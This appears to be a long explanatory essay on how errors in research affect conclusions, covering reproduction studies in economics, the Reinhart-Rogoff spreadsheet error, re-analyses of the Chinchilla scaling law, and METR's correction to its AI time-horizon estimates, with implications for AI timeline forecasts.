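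When teams in the study changed a reasonable choice in the analysis, such as the control variables or the sample, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their sign. Brodeur and colleagues left coding errors out of these re-analyses, so the 72% measures how sensitive results are to analysts' choices, not the share of conclusions that survived the errors. They report no matching figure for coding errors and say only that not all of them affected conclusions.

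About 8% of teams worked on their paper for more than 100 days, typically because they had found major coding errors or other problems and went through several rounds with the original authors. That would be about nine of the 110 papers. This only loosely indicates how many papers had major errors, since some teams may have settled one quickly.

Of about 80 papers with at least one significant result among the estimates compared, only three lost all their significant results in the re-analyses. This is a lenient standard, because the average report covered about 60 test statistics and a paper passes if a single significant result stays significant. On average, 29% of the tests in a report lost their significance.

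The sample was not random either. Few teams (3.6%) chose a paper because they doubted it, but journals that enforce code sharing probably publish more reliable work than other journals, and Brodeur and colleagues say their reproduction rate may be an "optimistic upper bound". Teams with more coding experience also found less robust results, so a uniformly expert group would probably have found fewer estimates robust.

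In 23 cases, teams rebuilt the analysis in other software or without relying on the original code. Three of these rebuilt analyses showed major differences from the original and ten showed minor ones. Another team ran the original code in a newer version of R, a statistical language, and about half of the paper's main claims were no longer supported because R had changed its default method of generating random numbers. Many AI timelines models also draw random numbers, and their developers can test for this weakness in minutes by rerunning the simulation with a different seed.

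### When a failed reproduction is not an error

Reproduction rates in other fields look much worse, mostly for reasons other than calculation errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study whose authors requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce 26% of them. A paper may be correct even if its authors do not share their data. The survey also cites projects that repeated experiments with new data and confirmed 36% of results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Results can fail to replicate because of small samples or chance, even when the original calculations were correct.

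The same problem affects a recent audit of machine-learning papers. Cheng reports that a US company set AI agents to reproduce the 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading conference. Among the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers and more than 80% for only eight. Missing files and incompatible software libraries caused some of the failures, and four papers relied on AI models that were no longer available. But the audit also found real reporting errors. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

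### Follow-ups with AI

AI has made much larger reproduction projects possible. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 articles from the five top economics journals. For 3,460 of them (78%), the model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in the article or its appendices. Like Bianchi's 99.2%, this is the share of papers with any flag, however minor.

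A further test measured how much the results depended on single data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This count may overstate the problem, because an estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign, and one such estimate is enough for an article to be included.

A discrepancy may also be the checker's fault. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* article about an experiment in which AI rebuilt the analyses of 48 social-science papers from their raw data and a description of the method. The AI and the original papers were about equally responsible for the discrepancies, though the papers' share was larger with better models.

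In an Institute for Replication experiment, described in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead. The teams reproduced 94%, 91% and 37% of results, respectively, and those without AI found the most major coding errors. But the experiment took place in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found that the share of errors the best AI checkers caught in a test set of research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. Bianchi's 60% therefore reflects an older generation of checkers, and a rerun today might find considerably more mistakes in the same papers.

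AI-written research seems to need this checking badly. According to the article quoted by Cowen, an AI verifier checked 1,000 policy evaluations written by AI agents, found errors in all of them, and rated at least one error as severe in 842. Forecasters who let an AI system write their model cannot assume that it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

### Reinhart and Rogoff

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, contained a famous spreadsheet error, but that error was only a small part of what was wrong with the paper. The paper compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt from 1946 to 2009. It reported average growth of −0.1% in years when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, against 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90%. Politicians cited the result to argue for spending cuts.

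Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst obtained the spreadsheet and published a critique in 2013, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* They calculated average growth above the 90% line as 2.2%, and identified three main causes of the difference:

- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. This dropped the first five countries in the alphabet, of which only Belgium would otherwise have contributed to the high-debt average.
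- The calculation left out the early post-war years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and mostly grew.
- Each country counted equally, however many years it had spent above the line. Britain's 19 years at 2.4% carried the same weight as New Zealand's single remaining year, 1951, at −7.6%.

The country averages in the critique make it possible to correct the result one step at a time. The first step below also fixes a small copying mistake in New Zealand's figure.

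| Correction, applied in order | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Fix the spreadsheet | 0.3% |
| Restore the missing years | 1.9% |
| Weight by years instead of countries | 2.2% |

The spreadsheet slip accounts for about 0.4 of the 2.3 percentage points, and the choices about data and weighting account for the other 1.9. The split between the missing years and the weighting depends on which is corrected first, so the table doesn't show that the missing years mattered much more. Correcting the weights first raises growth from 0.3% to 1.9%, and restoring the missing years then adds only 0.3 points. Either correction removes most of the distortion because it came from the two choices combined. Leaving out four years reduced New Zealand to one terrible year, and equal weighting then made that year a seventh of the average.

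Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their other choices. They said that the missing data had not yet been ready for use, and that weighting by years would let a few countries with long spells of high debt dominate the average. The second argument has some force, since 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent observations. The spreadsheet error could not be defended as a choice of method, which may be why it got the most attention.

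Whether the errors were decisive depends on the claim. Corrected average growth is 3.2% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.2% for debt above 90%, so growth is still lower in the highest group, but without the collapse originally reported. Reinhart and Rogoff had written in their abstract that above 90%, median growth falls by one percentage point and average growth by considerably more. The corrected fall in the average is one point, about what they had reported for the median. Fixing only the spreadsheet error would have left average growth in the highest group at 0.3%, still low enough to suggest a collapse. With all the corrections, the paper no longer supports the claim that growth stops at 90%, but it still supports a modest association between high debt and lower growth.

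Disagreement over such choices is normal in economics. In an experiment described in Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the same causal effect. Their estimates often differed by as much as the statistical uncertainty in the data. Giving all teams the same research design reduced agreement, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how teams cleaned and prepared the data, the stage at which Reinhart and Rogoff left out early post-war data.

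### A famous proof with a gap

In mathematics, a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it contains a serious error. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof ran to thousands of pages, and one case had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages, and the theorem held.

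Mathematicians had used the classification for decades, so a false result would probably have led to contradictions elsewhere. A faulty proof of a true theorem can usually be repaired. AI forecasts do not have the same protection, because a forecaster who corrects a wrong exponent in a model has no reason to expect the new version to give the same date.

### How many papers an error overturns

The closest thing to a measured rate of decisive errors comes from Refine, a company that sells research verification and so has a commercial reason to find errors. In the exercise Cowen quotes, Refine randomly sampled 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person checked it for serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. With a sample of 100,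 the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%. A grave error also does not necessarily reverse a paper's conclusion.

The stricter the criterion, the smaller the share of papers that meet it:

| Criterion | Papers checked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker flags any mistake (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2,500 in AI | 99% |
| AI flags any discrepancy (Schwartz and colleagues) | 4,452 in economics | 78% |
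| AI checker flags a potentially substantive mistake (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2,500 in AI | 27% |
| People find a coding error (Brodeur and colleagues) | 110 in economics and political science | about 25% |
| AI and a person find a grave error (Refine) | 100 in economics | 10% |
| No significant result survives re-analysis (Brodeur and colleagues) | about 80 in economics and political science | about 4% |

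Retractions are rarer still, at most a few per thousand papers according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. But they are a poor measure of how many papers are wrong, because someone has to find the error and then persuade the authors or the journal to act. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper, for example, was never retracted.

A thorough, public critique may not settle whether a conclusion still holds. For *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts whether the results of a famous 2001 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson still held after David Albouy challenged them in 2012. The experts reached no consensus, although slightly more of them sided with Albouy.

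Serious errors seem to affect about one economics paper in ten, and the share of papers that lose their main conclusion is probably smaller. AI forecasts may fare worse, because a forecast of a single date has no other results that could survive an error. An economics paper usually reports dozens of estimates, so a bug in one table can leave the others unaffected, and Brodeur's 4% depends heavily on this.

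## Re-analyses of scaling laws and compute extrapolations

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's loss to the resources used to train it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses and use it to plan a much larger one. Forecasters can use the same curve to turn projected computing power into a predicted date. Outsiders have re-analysed the best-known scaling law in enough detail to distinguish its errors and determine which ones mattered.

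### From a fitted curve to a date

The usual form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind:

> *L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Researchers estimate the five constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from training runs.

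Training compute *C*, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6*ND*. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore leaves less compute for data. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the equation and minimising the loss gives the best split:

> *N* ∝ *C*^*a* and *D* ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*), where *a* = β/(α + β)

If *a* is 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times the data. If *a* is 0.45, the same developer should use 8 times the parameters and almost 13 times the data.

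At the best split, the avoidable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−αβ/(α + β)), so a forecaster can choose a loss that seems to correspond to some ability, solve for the compute required, and look up the year when projected compute reaches that amount. With the best current estimates of α and β for the DeepMind data, the exponent is about −0.18, which means that halving the avoidable loss takes nearly 50 times the compute. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore cause a large error in the compute, and then in the date.

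### How the Chinchilla fit went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, varied model size within fixed compute budgets, and fitted the equation above to their runs. They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. On that basis, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

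The third method gave an odd result, an estimate for *a* of 0.454 with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI. Without a table of the original runs, they rebuilt the data from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and left out five models trained on very little data for their size.

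Fitting the same equation to the remaining 240 points gave different constants:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| *a*, as reported | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

After the first version of the critique appeared, one of DeepMind's lead authors explained that the main cause was an optimizer that stopped before reaching the best fit. The optimizer adjusts the curve's five constants step by step to reduce the mismatch between curve and data, and stops when its progress falls below a preset threshold. The DeepMind team had averaged the mismatch over its data points instead of summing it. The same constants minimise the sum and the average, but dividing by several hundred data points made each improvement several hundred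 times smaller, so progress fell below the threshold too early.

The second error came from rounding. The paper's text gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on the number of tokens, for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens this rounding inflates the data term by (10^11)^0.0049 − 1, or about 13%.

The two errors did different kinds of damage. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. Restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a curve fits the data, between the published constants and the refit. The early stop did more to distort the advice. Applying each set of constants to Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 operations gives these recommendations:

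| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The ratios vary with the budget, which is why they differ somewhat from the round figures of 70 and 20.

The same early stopping made the confidence interval too narrow. To calculate the interval, the DeepMind team refitted the curve to many resampled versions of the data and recorded how much *a* varied. Each time, the optimizer stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of observations, so the published interval would have required about 2,500 times as much data,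 or some 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind probably had between 400 and 500.

The critics may have introduced errors by reading losses from colours. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed much of that doubt by extracting 115 training runs from the drawing instructions in the original paper's PDF, where the height of each point gives the loss directly. Their estimate of *a* was about 0.50, with an interval more than 40 times as wide as the original. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut. The DeepMind author's explanation is more direct evidence of what happened, but in both cases the constants barely move from their starting values.

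### Whether the error was decisive

The error did not change the paper's main advice. DeepMind's other two methods supported scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected third method agrees with them. A developer who relied on the third method alone would have wasted fairly little compute. On the refitted curve, the 41-billion-parameter model in the table performs as well as a well-proportioned model trained with 11% less compute, because loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and tokens.

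A forecast of when loss will reach a given level is far more sensitive to the choice of constants. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a loss of 1.9, slightly lower than either curve predicts for Chinchilla's compute budget (1.92 with the unrounded published constants and 1.97 with the refit). The required compute is 1.0 × 10^24 operations with the published constants and 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 times as much, with the refitted ones. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, the two forecast dates are 2.4 years apart. A loss of 1.8 has a forecast date only with the published constants, because the refit raises *E*, the level below which loss can never fall, to 1.82.

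The same mechanical error was therefore harmless for one use of the curve but could be decisive for another. Other researchers were interested in the exact constants. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work on why scaling laws arise and on how to divide compute between training a model and running it. They did not test whether the corrected constants would change that work's conclusions, so the number of decisive errors in it is unknown.

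The original paper contained two warning signs: one of its three methods disagreed with the others, and an exponent had supposedly been estimated to within 0.001 from a few hundred runs. Even so, nobody published a correction for about two years. The disagreement could easily be mistaken for a weakness of the equation itself, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that it initially looked like one.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

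The scaling law that Chinchilla replaced led to much worse recommendations, although the causes researchers have identified lie in the experiments rather than the curve fitting. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size faster than data. The Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al., 2022) contradicted this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, reports that later studies found Kaplan's team had greatly underestimated how much data models need.

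Explaining the difference took another two years. Li and colleagues describe work by Porian and colleagues that traced it mainly to four choices:

- how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises at the start of training
- how the learning rate falls later on
- which parameters count towards a model's size
- other training settings, such as those that developers should adjust as models grow

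Porian and colleagues could reproduce either paper's result by changing these choices. The counting problem concerned the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. Leaving this layer out changes the slope of the curve because it makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

In the terms used for AI forecasts, these are mostly specification errors. Rerunning Kaplan's fitting code on Kaplan's data would have confirmed the published exponents. The conflict was discovered only because another team trained its own models in a different way. Kaplan's error was decisive for the question the paper set out to answer, while the Chinchilla error was not, although it looked more like a blunder.

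### How many scaling papers outsiders can check

Epoch AI could check Chinchilla only because the paper included a detailed plot. Li and colleagues looked at how much information 51 scaling papers provide:

| Information | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
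| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

Without analysis code, an outsider can rarely find a mistake like averaging instead of summing, because papers don't normally mention such details. Of the 51 papers, 32 provide no analysis code, so readers can't check for such mistakes directly, and 23 don't even describe how the curve was fitted.

The survey itself contains a small reporting error. Its table lists code for 19 of the 51 surveyed papers (37%), while the text gives "19 of 42" (45%). Most papers lack code by either count.

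These curves are also often fitted to little data. Among papers that reported the number of data points per law, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate, which matters for forecasts because they always go beyond the data.

### A bias in the popular shortcut

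DeepMind's second method avoided the optimizer problem, and many developers adopted it, including Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method can go wrong in another way. Researchers using it choose several compute budgets and train models of various sizes within each one. For each budget, they plot loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola, whose lowest point marks the best size. These curves are called IsoFLOP curves because all models on a curve used the same number of operations. The researchers then fit a line through the best sizes to see how they grow with compute.

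Real IsoFLOP curves are usually asymmetric, unlike the parabolas fitted to them. When α and β differ, loss rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other, which shifts the parabola's minimum away from the true one. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from the published Chinchilla equation and applied the method to it. With models ranging from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the method underestimated the best number of tokens for a much larger model by 5%. On a more asymmetric but still realistic curve, the error was 23%.

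Badly placed experiments can cause larger errors. Researchers do not know the best model size in advance, so they may test mostly models that are too large or too small. If this bias also changes as compute budgets grow, it distorts the slope of the fitted line, and the error increases the further the line is extrapolated. In simulations that combined both problems, errors reached 35%.

Czech and colleagues then digitised the runs that Meta had used to plan Llama 3, whose largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full equation, and training to that count would waste 6.5% of the compute. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they removed compute budgets with off-centre or nearly flat curves. As with Chinchilla, a large error in the recommended proportions wasted a modest amount of compute,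 so whether it was decisive depends on how much a developer minds using a few percent more.

They put the waste at $1.4 million, which may be only half the correct amount. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, that total implies that each H100 chip performs almost 10^15 useful operations a second. This is about the chip's full rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training, but they assumed that developers achieve only 50% of it. The 6.5% figure does not depend on the conversion to dollars.

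### Different curves that fit equally well

Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Chinchilla corrected the known errors, but the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters remained uncertain far beyond the data. At 10^26 operations, they found the data compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Predictions of loss are also uncertain at that distance. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, October 2026) measured how widely these predictions can vary among curves that fit the data about equally well.

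They used four sets of real training runs:

- 123 Chinchilla runs, digitised from the DeepMind paper
- 133 Llama 3 runs, digitised from Meta's report
- 149 runs on a public dataset called DCLM
- 81 runs from Delphi, an open scaling project

For each set, they fitted the five-constant equation in the standard way, by running an optimizer from each of 3,125 starting combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well. From these, they picked the curves that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

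The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. By the usual criterion, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer the standard fit to either curve.

Two problems contribute to this range. The first is poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the mismatch between curve and data. It divides the possible values of the curve's constants into boxes, works out the smallest mismatch that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best curve. By this standard, the usual fits had mismatches 2% to 180% above the minimum. Starting the optimisation from more points does not guarantee a better fit, since 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125 on the Llama 3 data.

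The second problem would remain even with a perfect optimizer. Over the range of the data, a steep curve with a high *E* can look almost the same as a shallow curve with a low *E*, and the two separate only at larger scales. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for very different models that explain the same data equally well. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose mismatch with the data was within 1% of the smallest possible, but whose compute requirements differed by a factor of 75.

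That example shows that the second problem can be severe, but not how severe it usually is. It had only ten data points, with 2% noise, and Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the underlying curve so that several fits would work. They lacked the compute to separate the two problems on the real datasets. Better optimisation would narrow the range of 14 to 146 by an unknown amount. The range could also be too narrow, because their search for the extreme curves may have missed more extreme ones and they did not account for random variation between training runs.

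A published curve can still be right when the range is wide. The Delphi team tested its predictions by training seven larger models, using up to about 300 times the compute of the runs behind its fit, and titled its report *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. Unlike the quality of the original fit, such a test can show that a curve was accurate.

### From compute to years

A factor of 14 or 146 in compute becomes a number of years once a forecaster assumes a growth rate:

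> years = log(compute factor) / log(annual growth factor)

| Annual growth in compute | Factor of 14 | Factor of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 3.6-fold | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, equally good curves would therefore give dates about two to four years apart. That is the gap between the most extreme curves, so a forecaster who chose one in the middle would be off by perhaps half as much. The gap is large compared with the length of the forecast, because compute takes only 4.5 years to grow 300-fold at that rate.

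The conversion assumes that growth is steady, that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter and that the forecaster knows which loss to aim for. It also leaves out algorithmic improvements. If these raise growth in effective compute to 10-fold a year, as in the last row, the dates move closer together, but the forecaster must also estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

It applies directly only to forecasts that use a loss threshold, and METR's timelines model and the AI Futures Model do not use one. But METR's automation curve is based on even less data than a scaling law, so there is little reason to expect its extrapolations to be less ambiguous.

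This ambiguity becomes an error only when a forecaster publishes a single fitted curve, or a narrow interval around it, as if the data excluded the alternatives.

### A break in the trend

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. The data allow a rare comparison between a smooth trend and what followed. Pachocki (2026) presented the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

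Two straight lines fit the data well. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a standard scaling law predicts that the avoidable loss will shrink by a constant percentage, so each year's improvement will be smaller than the last. The acceleration does not refute the law, because OpenAI may have suddenly used much more compute or much better methods, and the loss could then have fallen just as the law predicts. In that case the error would be in the projected inputs, and fitting α and β more carefully would not have prevented it.

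The cause of the break is still disputed. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the old trend was unusually slow and the new one is unusually fast, so neither is a good guide to 2027.

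Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. That change came well before February 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier slope but is unlikely to have caused a break in that month.

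An accurate forecast of loss can still be a poor forecast of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He notes that loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's data, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and he attributes most of the progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

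The same forecaster would then have missed the acceleration. At the end of 2025, a straight line fitted correctly to all of OpenAI's results would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 between February and November 2026. The actual fall was about 0.12, according to METR's fit.

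## A modelling mistake in METR's time horizon measure

A model's loss is a poor guide to its abilities, so forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizons instead, as the AI 2027 team did. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates the horizons, then tested how much other choices in its analysis affected the results. Readers can use these tests to compare the effect of a clear mistake with the ordinary uncertainty in the analysis.

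### From pass and fail to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this did not work for 29% of the tasks, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for these. Each AI system typically attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

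For each system, METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

> *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The fit has two parameters. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

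> 80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. These values give an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

A system with a 12-hour time horizon fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* in one place describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete. The horizon is also not the time an AI can work unattended, because AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

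### The penalty on the slope

METR meant to choose the *h* and β that made the observed passes and fails most likely. METR explained in a research note that its program also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² until 3 March 2026. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in small samples. Here it made every curve slightly too flat by pulling the slope towards zero, which METR saw no good reason to do.

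An invented example shows why a flatter curve favours a strong system. Suppose the system completes 70% of 3-hour tasks, and the curve pivots around that point as the slope changes:

| Slope β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 83 minutes | 10.1 hours |
| 0.6 | 73 minutes | 12.3 hours |

Flattening the curve lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% horizon by more than a fifth. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than its 50% horizon. The curve then pivots at a task length above that horizon, so flattening it lowers both horizons.

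Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, so the uncorrected figure was at most about 15 hours. METR fixed the mistake by multiplying the weight of the data by 10,000, so the penalty is still in the code but has no practical effect.

The mistake probably stood for almost a year, because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and refers to the penalty in its note as the original regularization. METR doesn't explain who noticed the mistake or how, either in the note or in the one-line entry in its log of updates. METR publishes its code and data, but rerunning the code would have produced the same flattened curves. Since 15 hours seemed no less plausible than 12, a plausibility check wouldn't have caught the mistake either, but an independent fit of the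 formula would have exposed the difference.

METR calls the penalty a modelling mistake. It was a specification error if someone chose it, or a mechanical error if it was included without anyone noticing.

### What 20% means for a forecast

If a forecaster starts from the newest system's horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach a target, cutting that horizon by 20% adds log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings. That delays the forecast date by about 1.3 months if horizons double every four months, as they have recently, or by 2.3 months at the seven-month pace that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found for the period since 2019.

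The full effect can be larger, because an error that inflates only the newest systems also makes the trend steeper. Suppose horizons really double every four months, and a forecaster draws a line through two systems released two years apart. If the later system's horizon is 25% too high, which a 20% cut would correct, the apparent doubling time is 3.8 months. The forecaster would then expect horizons to reach six doublings above the later system's true horizon in 21.6 months instead of 24. That is an error of 2.4 months, compared with 1.3 months from the inflated starting point alone. The slope would change less if the line were fitted to many systems.

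In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, just as METR made the correction, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best would have grown to only 6.4 hours in that time. The mistake was not decisive for her conclusion, because both the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours and the uncorrected one of about 15 are far above 6.4.

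Sampling error was a bigger threat to it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 6.4 hours. Cotra wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

### Choices that nobody would call mistakes

After the correction, METR reran its analysis with other defensible choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any system at the time. The table converts the resulting changes into months in the same way as above.

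| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Doublings | Months at a 4-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the slope penalty | up to −20% | 0.32 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Adjust for noisy task lengths | about −30% | 0.51 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Use a different success curve | up to −35% | 0.62 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Use private tasks only | −40% | 0.74 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Take the low end of a typical confidence interval | −50% | 1.00 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

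Only the first row corrects something that METR considers wrong, and it has the smallest effect.

The choice of curve matters because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

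METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard method. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives all AI systems the same slope. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, calculated from METR's figures, is about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the standard estimate. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, confirmed in October 2026 that a shared slope predicts better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 scores. So the standard method is probably not the best available, even without the mistake.

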